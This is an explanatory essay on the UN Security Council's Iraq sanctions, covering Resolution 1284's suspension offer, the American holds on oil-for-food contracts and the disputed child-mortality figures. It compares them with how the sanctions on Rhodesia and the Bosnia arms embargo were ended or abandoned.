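France, Russia and China gradually came to favour lifting the sanctions. China, France and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia took over in December 1991, had voted for both resolutions without asking for a time limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* collects the 39 resolutions the Council adopted on Iraq and Kuwait from 1992 to 2002, none of which ended the sanctions.

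The disagreement became open as the inspections broke down. Iraq stopped new inspections in August 1998, and the Council voted unanimously in September to suspend its sixty-day reviews. In October members drafted an offer of a comprehensive review if Iraq resumed cooperation. France, Russia and China wanted the offer to state that the export ban would end once Iraq met the terms of paragraph 22. The United States refused, although the wording came from a resolution it had voted for. On 31 October, a day after the Council sent its terms, Iraq ended its remaining cooperation with the UN Special Commission, the main inspection body. Iraq backed down in November, but the inspectors left for good in mid-December, just before the American and British bombing.

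Russia and China blamed the commission as well as Iraq. At the Security Council's December 1999 meeting, China's ambassador said that hundreds of inspections had gone well and only a few had caused minor problems, yet the commission had reported a lack of full cooperation. It had then withdrawn from Iraq without consulting the Council. Its defenders could answer that a country hiding weapons will open the sites where there is nothing to find. But its critics could also cite American newspaper reports from January 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's government.

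Most governments still applied the embargo. Cortright and Lopez (2000), in *Learning from the Sanctions Decade*, found it remarkable that so many states did so while openly opposing its continuation. They attributed this partly to how easy the oil embargo was to enforce while Iraq's neighbours kept the pipelines shut. They also concluded from Iraq and Libya that permanent members tend to use sanctions to pursue their own foreign policy aims, which may differ from those of the UN as a whole.

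For most of 1999 the permanent members negotiated over what to do next. In January the Council set up three panels under Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, on disarmament, humanitarian needs and missing Kuwaitis. Russia proposed in April that the Council simply adopt their recommendations, and its ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, later complained that others had blocked this. By June there were two rival drafts. France, Russia and China wanted to move Iraq's disarmament into long-term monitoring and to ease and then end the sanctions. Britain and the Netherlands proposed a stricter text, which became Resolution 1284.

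At this point, a draft lifting the sanctions might have won only four of the nine votes it needed, so the American and British vetoes alone may not have kept the sanctions in force. The American delegate thanked eight elected members for their early support of the stricter draft, and the Netherlands had co-sponsored it. That left Malaysia as the only elected member likely to side with France, Russia and China.

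The elected members knew about the vetoes, though, and some may have backed the stricter draft because nothing more generous could pass. Gambia's delegate called that draft "the lowest common denominator" and said that half a loaf was better than none. Brazil's delegate called it close to the best possible result given the "profound differences" within the Council. These remarks make it hard to treat the nine elected members' support as a free choice between the two drafts, although they don't prove that either country would have voted to lift the sanctions.

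### The offer to suspend the sanctions

The Council adopted Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes it as a compromise between members that insisted on disarmament first, mainly the United States and Britain, and those that wanted the economic sanctions lifted, mainly France and Russia. The Council removed the ceiling on the oil Iraq could sell under UN supervision to pay for food and medicine. It also created a new inspection body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and offered to suspend the ban on civilian trade.

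Cortright and Lopez explain why members turned to suspension. A proposal to end the sanctions would have forced a bitter debate in the Council, while suspension allowed it to keep some controls and go on bargaining with Iraq. But the offer came with a long procedure, which the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) reproduces in full:

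1. The secretary-general would appoint an executive chairman for UNMOVIC, and the Council would have to approve both the appointment and the chairman's plan for the organization.
2. Within sixty days of starting work in Iraq, UNMOVIC and the IAEA would each draw up a work programme listing the key disarmament tasks that remained. The Council would have to approve these too.
3. Once both bodies had reported that their monitoring system was fully operational, Iraq would have to cooperate with them "in all respects" for 120 days.
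4. The Council would have to agree on financial controls to stop Iraq from buying prohibited goods.
5. The Council would vote to suspend the ban on civilian trade for 120 days, and would have to vote again every 120 days to keep it suspended.

Even then, the Council had only expressed "its intention" to suspend the ban. A permanent member could block the chairman, the organizational plan, the work programmes, the financial controls or the suspension itself. The suspension would then need renewing about three times a year, and a permanent member could block each renewal. If the head of either inspection body reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the sanctions would return without a vote on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise, and a permanent member could veto that decision too. Lifting the sanctions permanently still required an agreement under Resolution 687.

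France had proposed some of these safeguards itself. Its ambassador, Alain Dejammet, told the Council that only another positive decision could extend a suspension and that the sanctions would return automatically if Iraq stopped cooperating. France evidently thought that firm guarantees would persuade the United States and Britain to let a suspension begin. China wanted a suspension to continue automatically for as long as the inspectors' reports were good. Malaysia's ambassador argued that Iraq could not plan its economic recovery unless the renewals were somewhat predictable. This objection was serious, since few companies would invest in an oilfield if their permission to trade might run out in four months.

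Members also disagreed about how much Iraq had to do to earn a suspension. They had dropped the phrase "full cooperation", which Russia considered dangerous because the United States and Britain had justified the 1998 bombing by saying Iraq had not fully cooperated. Under the final wording, UNMOVIC's chairman would consider the "progress made" on the remaining tasks. France and Russia concluded that Iraq only had to make progress on the tasks. Dejammet reasoned that the Council should lift the sanctions outright if Iraq finished them, so it made no sense to require Iraq to finish them for a partial and temporary suspension. Lavrov warned that earlier wording would have let some members "postpone suspension endlessly".

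The American delegate, Peter Burleigh, read the text differently. If Iraq fulfilled the key remaining tasks and met the other requirements, he said, "the Council, including the United States, can decide whether to recognize that cooperation" by suspending sanctions. On this reading, Iraq had to finish the tasks, not merely make progress on them, and the United States could still refuse to suspend the sanctions. Lifting the sanctions altogether would require Iraq to meet "the full range of obligations", after which the Council "can make a decision". Burleigh added that the United States thought compliance highly unlikely while Hussein remained in power. He did not use the term "reverse veto", but his statement is about as plain an account of it as a government has given in the Council chamber.

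France, Russia and China could each have vetoed the resolution, but a veto would have left the sanctions in place under the old terms, with no inspectors in Iraq and without the new humanitarian measures. A permanent member that wants sanctions to end gains from vetoing a new resolution only if that resolution is worse than the existing sanctions. Lavrov said Russia abstained because the sponsors had made serious changes at its insistence. Dejammet called the text imperfect but "the only way open to us today".

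### Why the suspension never happened

Iraq rejected Resolution 1284 within days and refused to admit the new inspectors. China's ambassador had foreseen this, asking the Council how Iraq could be willing to cooperate when the draft offered no light at the end of the tunnel. Still, the immediate cause of the failure was Iraq's refusal, not a veto. The United States and Britain never had to vote on a suspension, and it is uncertain whether they would have blocked one if Iraq had cooperated for 120 days.

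France, Russia and China used their influence over the first step. In January 2000 the secretary-general, Kofi Annan, proposed Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who had led the old commission until 1997, as UNMOVIC's chairman. Russia and China objected, with French support, and the Council settled on another Swede, Hans Blix. The Council had intended to consider a suspension within twelve months if Iraq met the conditions, but when that period ended in December 2000, Blix's inspectors had not yet entered the country.

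By then some states had begun to test what the embargo allowed. In September 2000 Russian and French aircraft flew to Baghdad, and France argued that the sanctions did not forbid passenger flights and that it only had to notify the sanctions committee. In 2001 Britain and the United States proposed freeing most civilian imports while tightening controls on military goods and smuggling. Russia threatened a veto, and they withdrew the plan. Russia wanted a clear route to lifting the sanctions and feared that a milder version would last longer. It also had valuable contracts with Iraq to protect. It agreed to a revised version in May 2002.

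Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, under threat of an American invasion. Blix presented UNMOVIC's draft work programme to the Council on 19 March 2003, the day after the inspectors left Iraq and the day before the invasion began, so the 120 days of cooperation never started.

### The reversal of spring 2003

Baghdad fell on 9 April 2003. A week later President George W. Bush called on the UN to lift the economic sanctions, but the American government needed the votes of countries that had opposed the war. American forces controlled Iraq's oilfields, but the Council's resolutions still banned buying Iraqi oil outside the UN programme, and the UN held the proceeds. The Fourth Freedom Forum pointed out that the sanctions had to end to clarify how oil exports would resume and to remove barriers to trade and investment.

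Russia now insisted on the conditions in Resolution 687. Lavrov, still Russia's ambassador, said Russia did not oppose lifting the sanctions, but UN inspectors first had to confirm that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. In 1999 he had told the Council that Iraq was no longer a threat. On 22 April France offered to suspend the civilian sanctions at once, but wanted UN inspectors to certify disarmament before the Council lifted them permanently. The United States refused to let the inspectors back and sent its own teams.

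The two sides had largely exchanged positions. After demanding complete proof of disarmament for twelve years, the United States wanted to lift the sanctions without it, while Russia, which had long argued that the Council asked for too much, now wanted the proof. Paragraph 22 supported the Russian and French case as well as it had once supported the American one. Russia and France insisted on certification partly because they wanted the UN to have a real role in governing Iraq and had commercial interests there. Iraq also owed Russia several billion dollars. Certification was useful to them mainly because the United States needed their agreement to lift the sanctions.

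The bargaining had a deadline of 3 June, when the secretary-general's emergency authority to run the oil programme would expire. The United States, Britain and Spain introduced a draft on 9 May. They revised it to strengthen the role of the UN's representative in Iraq, to allow six months rather than four to close the oil programme, and to have the Council review the arrangements within a year. On 22 May the Council adopted it as Resolution 1483 by fourteen votes to none, with Syria not taking part. France and Russia had held up the lifting of the sanctions for about five weeks without publicly promising a veto.

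Resolution 1483 ended the ban on civilian trade and finance with Iraq. It let the occupying powers, the United States and Britain, spend Iraq's oil revenue through a new Development Fund for Iraq, with outside auditors, and cut the share of that revenue going to compensation for the 1990 invasion from 25 to 5 percent. The Council never made the finding that paragraph 22 required. It replaced that condition with a new decision, which it could have done at any time since 1991 if nine members had voted for it and no permanent member had vetoed it.

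Other parts of the system lasted much longer. The arms embargo stayed in force, though in June 2004 the Council exempted weapons for Iraq's new government. The Council had also promised in Resolution 1483 to revisit the mandate of UNMOVIC, the weapons inspection body, but did not end it until June 2007. UNMOVIC spent the four years in between at UN headquarters, funded by Iraqi oil money, studying satellite images of Iraq because it could not enter the country. Fourteen members voted to close it, and Russia abstained, complaining that the Council still had no formal confirmation that Iraq had disarmed.

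The restrictions that Resolution 687 placed on Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile activities ended in December 2010. Iraq kept paying compensation from its oil revenue until January 2022, $52.4 billion in total.

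## Effects of the deadlock over Iraq: held contracts, child deaths and Iraq's incentives

The sanctions on Iraq would have hurt civilians under any voting rule, because they cut off the oil income that paid for most of the country's food. It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the Council's inability to change or end them. Gordon (2024), in *The legacy of the UN Security Council sanctions on Iraq*, blames much of it on obscure procedures, including the reverse veto, the holds on import contracts and the need for consensus in the 661 Committee, the sanctions committee created by Resolution 661. The reverse veto kept the sanctions as a whole in force. The Council could still have changed the consensus rule, which governed what Iraq could buy while they lasted, without lifting the sanctions.

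### How one member could block an import

The 661 Committee decided by consensus, so any of its fifteen members, elected or permanent, could block a decision. One objection was enough to keep a shipment out, even if the other fourteen members wanted to let it in.

The members soon disagreed about food, which Resolution 661 allowed into Iraq only "in humanitarian circumstances". Gordon, a philosopher who studies sanctions, described the dispute at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing, *The U.N. Oil-for-Food Program* (2005). She recalled that the United States took the phrase to mean something close to famine, whereas Cuba and Yemen thought one child going to bed hungry was enough. The United States also blocked glue for school textbooks, and when other members kept asking why, its delegate finally said that the Americans cared about the horses.

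The consensus rule made it just as hard to help Iraq's neighbours. Jordan did between a tenth and a fifth of its business with Iraq. In 1990 it asked for relief under Article 50 of the UN Charter, which lets states consult the Council when sanctions on another country damage their own economies. Thomas Schweich, chief of staff at the American mission to the UN, told the same hearing that the committee postponed the request month after month. After nine months Jordan wrote that it was resuming its imports of Iraqi oil, and the committee replied that it took note. Paul Conlon, the committee's former deputy secretary, disputed Schweich's description of this exchange. On either account, the embargo weakened without a Council vote.

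From December 1996, Iraq bought most of its legal imports through the oil-for-food programme. Saddam Hussein had refused an earlier version in 1991, objecting that Iraq would not control the contracts. Under Resolution 986, which the Council adopted in April 1995, Iraq could choose its customers and suppliers, but the customers paid into an account controlled by the UN.

Iraq first had to submit a plan listing everything it wanted to buy. The Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN unit that ran oil-for-food, checked each contract against the plan, and the weapons inspectors checked it for items of military use. The contract then went to the 661 Committee, where any member could place a hold on it, for any reason or none. Schweich told Congress that this was not a veto, since the member was only withholding its consent. Gordon saw no difference in practice, and there seems to be none, since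 the goods stayed out of Iraq either way.

### Who placed the holds, and why

The UN published the value of the held contracts every week, so the holds left a public record, unlike most disputes inside the Council. Gordon put the value at $150 million in November 1998. It had reached $1.64 billion by the end of May 2000, according to UN figures reported by Agence France Presse (2000), and was over $3 billion by February 2001.

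The United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002) for the week ending 12 July 2002 lists 2,200 contracts on hold, worth almost $5.5 billion, the highest known figure. About $4.7 billion of this was for humanitarian supplies and the rest for oil equipment. That week the committee released 50 contracts worth $43 million and put another 79, worth $190 million, on hold. Held contracts came to roughly 13 percent of the value of everything the UN had approved or held since the programme began.

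The United States was responsible for nearly all of the holds, as Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) reported that February. Gordon attributed only 3 to 5 percent of them to Britain. In March 2000, the British minister Peter Hain told Parliament that there were 166 British holds among more than 17,500 applications. Most other members gave the contracts a cursory look, while about sixty American officials examined them.

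The United States usually justified its holds by saying that the goods were "dual-use", meaning that Iraq could use them for weapons as well as for civilian purposes. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but is also a poison gas. The concern was reasonable in a country that had hidden a biological weapons programme for four years, but the American government applied the term very widely. According to Gordon's *Invisible War*, it covered water pipes, laundry detergent and children's vaccines. She told Congress that American officials tended to treat anything connected with infrastructure as dual-use, while France and Russia answered that the economy could not function without infrastructure. By January 2002 about 30 percent of the electricity and water contracts, by value, were on hold.

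Some decisions are hard to explain by security alone. In mid-2001, while the United States was seeking votes for a new import system, it released holds on $80 million of contracts with Chinese companies. One was for telephone equipment from Huawei, which the Pentagon had accused of breaking the sanctions. The United States was also much less strict about corruption. Iraq was overpaying some suppliers and taking part of the money back as kickbacks. Gordon said UN staff had pointed out suspicious prices in more than seventy contracts, and no committee member, including the United States, had blocked any of them for that reason. Schweich thought there had been a few American holds over prices, but agreed that the vast majority concerned dual-use goods.

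The United States and Britain did use the consensus rule against another of Iraq's schemes. Iraq tried to get the committee to approve a low oil price at the start of each month, so that it could charge buyers an illegal surcharge. From about 2000 the two governments withheld their agreement until the end of the month, when they knew what the market price had been. Schweich said this cut the room for surcharges from about 50 cents a barrel to 5 cents. But buyers now had to load oil without knowing what it would cost, which made Iraqi oil less attractive. Gordon lists the policy among the procedures that did harm.

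Oil revenue then fell short, partly because Iraq halted exports for a month in April 2002 in protest against Israel. In July, 1,001 contracts worth about $2 billion had UN approval but no funding. So releasing all the held contracts that month would not have brought $5.5 billion of goods into Iraq, at least not quickly.

### The review list of 2002

On 14 May 2002, in Resolution 1409, the Council unanimously replaced case-by-case approval with a Goods Review List. The list ran to 300 pages, according to *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*, and covered civilian goods with a possible military use. The rules, which the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) sets out, worked as follows:

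1. The Office of the Iraq Programme registered each application within ten working days.
2. Experts from the two inspection bodies, UNMOVIC and the IAEA, then had ten working days to check it against the list. If they did nothing in that time, the application counted as approved.
3. Goods that were not on the list could go ahead, even if the same contract included something that was. Military goods remained illegal.
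4. Listed goods went to the 661 Committee, which had ten working days to approve them, refuse them or ask for more information. If it did nothing, they too counted as approved.

A member could still keep a listed item out, but it now had to act within a deadline, and it could no longer stop an entire water project because of one pump. No member could block goods that were not on the list. The Council had already taken a smaller step in this direction in December 1999, when it arranged for lists of uncontroversial goods, such as food and basic medicines, that did not need the committee's approval.

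The new rules did not take effect until mid-July 2002, eight months before the Iraq war began. The following month, the United Nations (2002) reported that only about $25 million of some $5 billion in old holds had been cleared under them. Syria's ambassador voted for the resolution but called it "incomprehensible" that the Council went on imposing sanctions for an unlimited time.

The 2002 reform is evidence that the holds came from the consensus rule, and that a different procedure could have avoided them from the start. The United States opposed lifting the sanctions as firmly in 2002 as before, yet the Council could still free most civilian trade. The veto mattered because changing the procedure took a new resolution, and a Russian veto threat had already delayed the 2002 resolution by a year.

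### The half-million figure

Critics often said that the sanctions had killed 500,000 children. The figure comes from a survey that UNICEF, the UN children's fund, carried out between February and May 1999. UNICEF ran the survey itself in the Kurdish north, which Saddam Hussein no longer controlled. In the centre and south, his government supplied the interviewers, who asked women in about 24,000 households about all the children they had borne and which had died.

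For the centre and south, the results indicated that the under-five mortality rate had more than doubled, from 56 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. UNICEF's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths between 1991 and 1998 if the 1980s decline in child mortality had continued. That figure was the gap between reported deaths and a projection, so it reflected the lack of further decline as well as any actual rise in mortality. It also did not separate the effect of sanctions from other causes, such as the 1991 bombing of power stations and waterworks.

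Richard Garfield, a public health researcher at Columbia University, had published a lower estimate earlier in 1999. He used a range of social and health indicators to estimate that there were at least 100,000, and more probably 227,000, excess deaths among young children between August 1991 and March 1998. He attributed about a quarter of these mainly to the Gulf War and most of the rest to the sanctions.

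There was already reason to be cautious about surveys in Iraq. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, recount that researchers suggested a figure of 567,000 child deaths after a small 1995 survey in Baghdad, which also used government interviewers. One of the researchers later returned with foreign supervisors and reinterviewed some of the mothers. Many of the deaths could not be confirmed, and some had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

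Three large nationwide surveys conducted after the 2003 invasion, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, each put the under-five mortality rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, less than a third of UNICEF's figure for the centre and south. They showed a slight rise in 1991, far short of a doubling. Dyson (2009) had already noticed the discrepancy in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq*, when only two of these surveys were available. The UN quietly lowered its own estimates of Iraqi child mortality in 2009.

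Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted. They infer this from the survey's mismatch with later surveys and from the government's role in the fieldwork. They can't say whether officials falsified the interviews or changed the data afterwards, but the government had a motive and an opportunity, and deliberate manipulation is by far the most likely explanation.

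Mothers sometimes leave out children who died long ago, but such omissions probably don't explain the low rates in the later surveys. The organizers of the 2004 survey worried about this and interviewed every household a second time, but the rates were still low. Mothers are also more likely to leave out older deaths, which should have hidden more deaths from the 1980s than from the 1990s and made any rise look larger. Iraq's new rulers also had no obvious reason to make Saddam Hussein's last decade look healthier. GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* rejects the 2017 study, but the agreement among three surveys is hard to dismiss. It is also evidence against Garfield's estimate, which implied a substantial rise in mortality.

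Supporters of the invasion also relied on the UNICEF survey. Tony Blair told Britain's Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that removing Saddam Hussein had cut child mortality from 130 per 1,000 to 40. Most of that drop never happened, because the rate was already near 40 before the war.

### What the sanctions did to civilians, and what the deadlock added

The sanctions did considerable harm even without a huge rise in child deaths. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, and Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the sanctions greatly reduced its ability to buy food and medicine. The government's rationing and its growing skill at evading the embargo probably prevented many deaths. National income per head fell from about $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000), though Iraqi economic statistics from these years are unreliable. Gordon also points to the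 disappearance of the middle class, the growth of criminal networks and the lasting effects of malnutrition.

Iraq's child mortality fell broadly in step with Syria's and Jordan's in the 1970s, but by 2010–15 it was roughly twice as high as in most neighbouring countries. The sanctions may have contributed to this gap, but the decline in child mortality began to slow in the early 1980s, during the war with Iran, and the slowdown continued after the sanctions ended. Dyson and Cetorelli call the sanctions a very small part of the troubles that Saddam Hussein brought on Iraq. This claim goes further than their evidence, since surveys of child deaths don't measure poverty, illness or lost schooling.

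Much of the economic damage came before the reverse veto could have caused it. Iraq lost its oil exports in August 1990, and until 1995 it was clearly violating the disarmament terms. Saddam Hussein refused the 1991 oil-for-food offer, which deprived Iraqis of about five years of legal imports. By the time Iraq might have qualified for relief, the oil-for-food programme was under way and conditions were improving. Even then, the Council may not have had the votes to lift the sanctions.

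The held contracts are a clearer case of harm by a single blocking member, because most of the other fourteen members had no objection to the goods. The amount of harm is uncertain. The value of the contracts could understate it, since a power station may stand idle because one part is missing. It could also overstate the harm, because money was short in 2002. The mortality surveys can't separate the effect of the holds from the effects of the embargo itself, the war damage or the government's own policies.

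### Whether Iraq stopped complying because it saw no reward

Caron predicted that the reverse veto would also weaken compliance, because a government has no reason to comply if it expects sanctions to continue whatever it does. Suppose the government values an end to the sanctions at B and the burden of complying at C. It thinks the sanctions will end with probability p if it complies and q if it does not. It gains from complying only if (p − q) × B is greater than C. When a permanent member says it will veto any relief while the current leader is in power, p falls towards q, and even easy compliance stops being worthwhile.

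Schweich told Congress that the sanctions "would have been lifted" had Saddam Hussein complied. But American officials had repeatedly said otherwise in the 1990s, and Iraq had to judge its chances from those statements. Washington and London's demand for a new leader can't explain why Iraq began to cheat, because Iraq had first denied its biological weapons programme some weeks earlier.

The next few years fit Caron's prediction better. After Washington and London softened their demand in March 1993, Iraq accepted permanent monitoring that November and recognized Kuwait a year later. Cortright and Lopez count Iraq as a partial success for sanctions because they consider partial compliance a more realistic test than surrender. Still, Iraq kept its biological programme secret throughout this period, even though its hopes of relief should have been relatively high.

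The decisions of 1997 and 1998 are the best evidence of how the deadlock affected Iraq's incentives. Albright said in March 1997 that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions. On 23 October the Council threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling if they obstructed inspectors, but France, Russia and China abstained, along with Egypt and Kenya. Six days later Iraq announced that it would no longer accept American inspectors. Albright's speech may have persuaded Iraq that it had little to lose. The abstentions may instead have persuaded it that the Council was too divided to punish it, which fits the timing better. Clinton's remark about sanctions lasting "until the end of time" came after Iraq had expelled the Americans, so it could only have influenced Iraq's later decisions.

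In February 1998, with the United States threatening to bomb, Iraq agreed to open eight presidential sites to inspection. In return, Kofi Annan promised to bring the lifting of sanctions to the Council's full attention. In early August Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, demanded that Richard Butler, the chief inspector, report that Iraq had disarmed. Butler refused, and two days later Iraq stopped new inspections.

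The best evidence for Caron's argument comes from October 1998, when the United States kept the Council's offer from including the promise to end the export ban, and Iraq broke off its remaining cooperation. But Iraq had already stopped new inspections and had demanded a certificate of disarmament while many of the inspectors' questions were still unanswered. It seems to have wanted the export ban lifted before it had done what the Council required.

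The Iraq Survey Group's final report of 2004, usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, gives the fullest account of Saddam Hussein's reasoning. Duelfer's team concluded that after 1991 Saddam wanted to end the sanctions more than anything except to keep his government in power. He cooperated with inspectors to win support for lifting the sanctions, but he resented the intrusion and meant to keep the expertise to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended. The team attributed Iraq's break with the inspectors in 1998 partly to frustration that years of inspections had brought no relief from sanctions. Its evidence came largely from interviews with prisoners, who had reasons to shape their answers, and it found no written plan to revive the weapons programmes.

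Such a leader would respond to incentives, as Caron supposed, but he would also have strong reasons not to comply fully. The Duelfer report names Iran as the main reason Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the option of such weapons. Iraq had fought Iran for eight years and had used chemical weapons against its troops. In June 2004 Saddam Hussein, by then a prisoner, told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American retaliation for keeping the inspectors out. If this is true, a firm American promise to lift the sanctions might not have been enough to make him comply, because the inspections required in return would also have shown Iran that Iraq was defenceless.

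This explanation also has problems. Iraq kept saying it had no banned weapons, which would have weakened any deterrent, although its obstruction of the inspectors left room for doubt. In November 2002, under threat of invasion, it let the inspectors back in. Iran was as close as ever, so Saddam Hussein was willing to accept the risk from Iran when the alternative was bad enough. He was also a defeated prisoner when he spoke to Piro, and had reason to present his conduct as strategy.

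Oil-for-food also weakened Iraq's incentive to comply. The Duelfer report, as quoted at the House Committee on Government Reform hearing, says the programme "rescued Baghdad's economy from a terminal decline created by sanctions". The government had income from legal oil sales, kickbacks and smuggling, so it had less to gain from a formal end to the sanctions, and B fell as well as p. France and Russia could not overcome an American veto, but their sympathy could help Iraq by loosening enforcement. In December 1999 the Council removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales, and Iraq benefited without admitting any inspectors.

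The American refusal to promise sanctions relief probably contributed to the break in 1998. It is much less likely that a promise alone would have produced full disclosure, since Iraq had begun hiding its weapons before the refusal and still feared Iran. A promise would at least have shown whether Iraq was willing to finish disarming.

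## Rhodesia, Bosnia and Libya: states that stopped complying before sanctions were lifted

A reverse veto keeps sanctions legally in force, but it can't make governments apply them, as Jordan's purchases of Iraqi oil showed. Apart from criticizing a state that disobeys, the Council can mainly respond by passing another resolution against it, which any permanent member can also veto. In the cases of Rhodesia, Bosnia and Libya, governments announced that they would stop applying or enforcing sanctions that the Council had not yet lifted.

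### Rhodesia: the claim that sanctions end by themselves

Ian Smith's white minority government declared Rhodesia, a British colony, independent in November 1965. The Council imposed partial sanctions in December 1966 and a near-total trade ban in May 1968, neither with an end date. South Africa never applied them, and neither did Portugal while it ruled neighbouring Mozambique. From 1972 American companies imported Rhodesian chrome under a law Congress had passed despite the sanctions. President Carter signed the law's repeal in March 1977.

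In late 1979 Britain brought the Rhodesian government and the guerrillas fighting it to talks at Lancaster House in London. Rhodesia agreed to return to British rule until elections, and on 12 December a British governor, Lord Soames, arrived in the capital. That day Britain told the Council that it was ending its sanctions. It argued that the Council had imposed sanctions because the rebellion threatened international peace, and that now the rebellion was over, the sanctions had achieved their purpose and member states had fulfilled their duty under Article 25 to apply them. On this theory, sanctions lapse without a vote once they achieve their purpose. Carter revoked the American sanctions on 16 December in *Executive Order 12183* (1979), and Canada and New Zealand also lifted theirs before the Council acted.

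African states and the Soviet Union objected that only the Council could end the sanctions. On 18 December the General Assembly agreed, declaring that the sanctions "can only be revoked by a decision of the Council" and that any state ending them alone would violate Article 25. A government that cared mainly about majority rule could also fairly say that the sanctions had not yet worked. The guerrillas did not accept the ceasefire terms until 17 December, five days after Britain had declared the purpose of the sanctions met, and elections were more than two months away.

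Britain's theory had the clear advantage of avoiding a Soviet veto. If only a vote could end the sanctions, the Soviet Union, which armed one of the guerrilla movements, could have kept them in force against a territory that Britain now governed. The Council ended the sanctions by thirteen votes to none on 21 December, the day the parties signed the Lancaster House agreement. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia abstained, and the Soviet Union only denounced the British decision in its *Letter dated 21 December 1979* to the Council's president.

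The Council noted in the preamble to *Security Council resolution 460 (1979)* that Britain had "resumed its responsibility as the administering Power". Members thus accepted the main fact behind the British argument but still voted to end the sanctions. That vote, which Britain and the United States supported, would have been pointless if the sanctions had already lapsed, so the episode came to count against automatic lapse.

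Rhodesia is a limited precedent. The Assembly's declaration bound nobody, Britain could treat the Council's vote as a formality, and the effect of a Soviet veto was never tested. But the case for automatic lapse was about as strong there as it could be, since the end of a rebellion is a fairly public event, and most states still did not accept that a government could decide for itself that the sanctions were over. By February 1991, when the Soviet Union proposed that the resolutions on Iraq should lapse, Britain and the United States had also changed their position and held that sanctions do not lapse automatically.

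### Bosnia: an embargo that the United States stopped enforcing

In September 1991 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 713, which imposed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia until the Council decided otherwise. Bosnia, then a Yugoslav republic, became independent the following spring and was soon at war with Bosnian Serb forces, who had taken over much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. The Bosnian government had far fewer heavy weapons and could not legally buy more.

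On 29 June 1993 five elected members, Cape Verde, Djibouti, Morocco, Pakistan and Venezuela, proposed a draft to exempt the Bosnian government from the arms embargo. The United States voted with them and the other nine members abstained, so the draft fell three votes short. Britain, France and Russia had made clear they would veto it if it won enough support, but they did not need to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Refuses to Lift Bosnia Arms Embargo*, the sponsors knew the draft would fail and wanted the major powers' positions on the record.

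The threats may have affected the count, because a member that expected the draft to fail had little to lose by abstaining. Hungary abstained in June, but the Croatian news agency Hina lists it among the 109 states that voted in December for a General Assembly resolution urging the Council to consider an exemption. Another 57 states abstained, including Brazil, China and every member of the European Union, Spain among them. If Brazil, China and Spain would have abstained in the Council in any case, the June draft could have reached nine votes only if Hungary, Japan and New Zealand had all voted for it. That is possible but unlikely. The Assembly's resolution was only advisory, which made it easier to support than the Council draft.

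Britain and France had a better reason to block a change than the United States had over Iraq, because they had peacekeepers on the ground. France had 6,300 troops in the former Yugoslavia and had lost eleven. The British ambassador, David Hannay, called lifting the embargo "a solution of despair" that would tempt the Bosnian Serbs and Croats to fight harder and would cripple the aid effort. Venezuela's ambassador, Diego Arria, argued for lifting it on the basis of the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter. The Council was neither protecting the Bosnian government nor letting it arm itself.

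That September Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had chosen to sit in its genocide case at the International Court of Justice, suggested that if the embargo was in effect assisting genocide, it might no longer be binding, and states could then disregard it. The Court as a whole did not take up the idea.

In November 1994, the United States stopped enforcing the arms embargo on Bosnia because Congress had passed a law requiring it to. American warships in the Adriatic no longer stopped ships carrying arms to Bosnia or Croatia, though they still stopped arms bound for Serbia. American intelligence agencies also stopped telling their allies about shipments to Bosnia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Stop Blocking Bosnia Arms Shipments*, the administration would still obey the embargo in principle but refuse to enforce it.

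The American withdrawal made little difference at sea. *US accused of aiding Bosnian forces* (Block, 1994) reported that the allied navies had challenged 42,000 ships since 1992, boarded 3,200 and found arms for Bosnia on three. The Moscow Times' *NATO Continues Embargo* reported that NATO was continuing the patrols and that its military committee thought the withdrawal unlikely to weaken them. Most of Bosnia's weapons came by land or air. Many came from Iran through Croatia, and in April 1994 the Clinton administration had secretly decided not to object. That decision probably helped the Bosnian army more than the public withdrawal in November.

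Bosnia's UN ambassador, Muhamed Sacirbey, hoped that the American announcement would start "almost a campaign of civil disobedience". In July 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica, a group of Muslim countries declared the embargo invalid, but the Council left it in place. Opponents of the American move blamed it for making the war worse. *End of U.S. Arms Embargo Adds to Bosnia Conflict*, a Los Angeles Times analysis written three days after the change, describes it as one cause of a sharp escalation. This is doubtful, because the Bosnian army's offensive around Bihac had begun about two weeks before the change.

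By the summer of 1995 many in Congress wanted the United States to abandon the embargo altogether. The Senate debated a bill to do so (Congressional Record, *Bosnia and Herzegovina Self-Defense Act of 1995*, 1995) and passed it on 26 July by 69 votes to 29. The House also passed it, but President Clinton vetoed it on 11 August. His administration argued that if the United States ignored an embargo it disliked, other countries would feel free to ignore the sanctions it valued, such as those on Iraq and Libya. This risk is serious for a permanent member, which is likely to have helped shape most of the sanctions in force.

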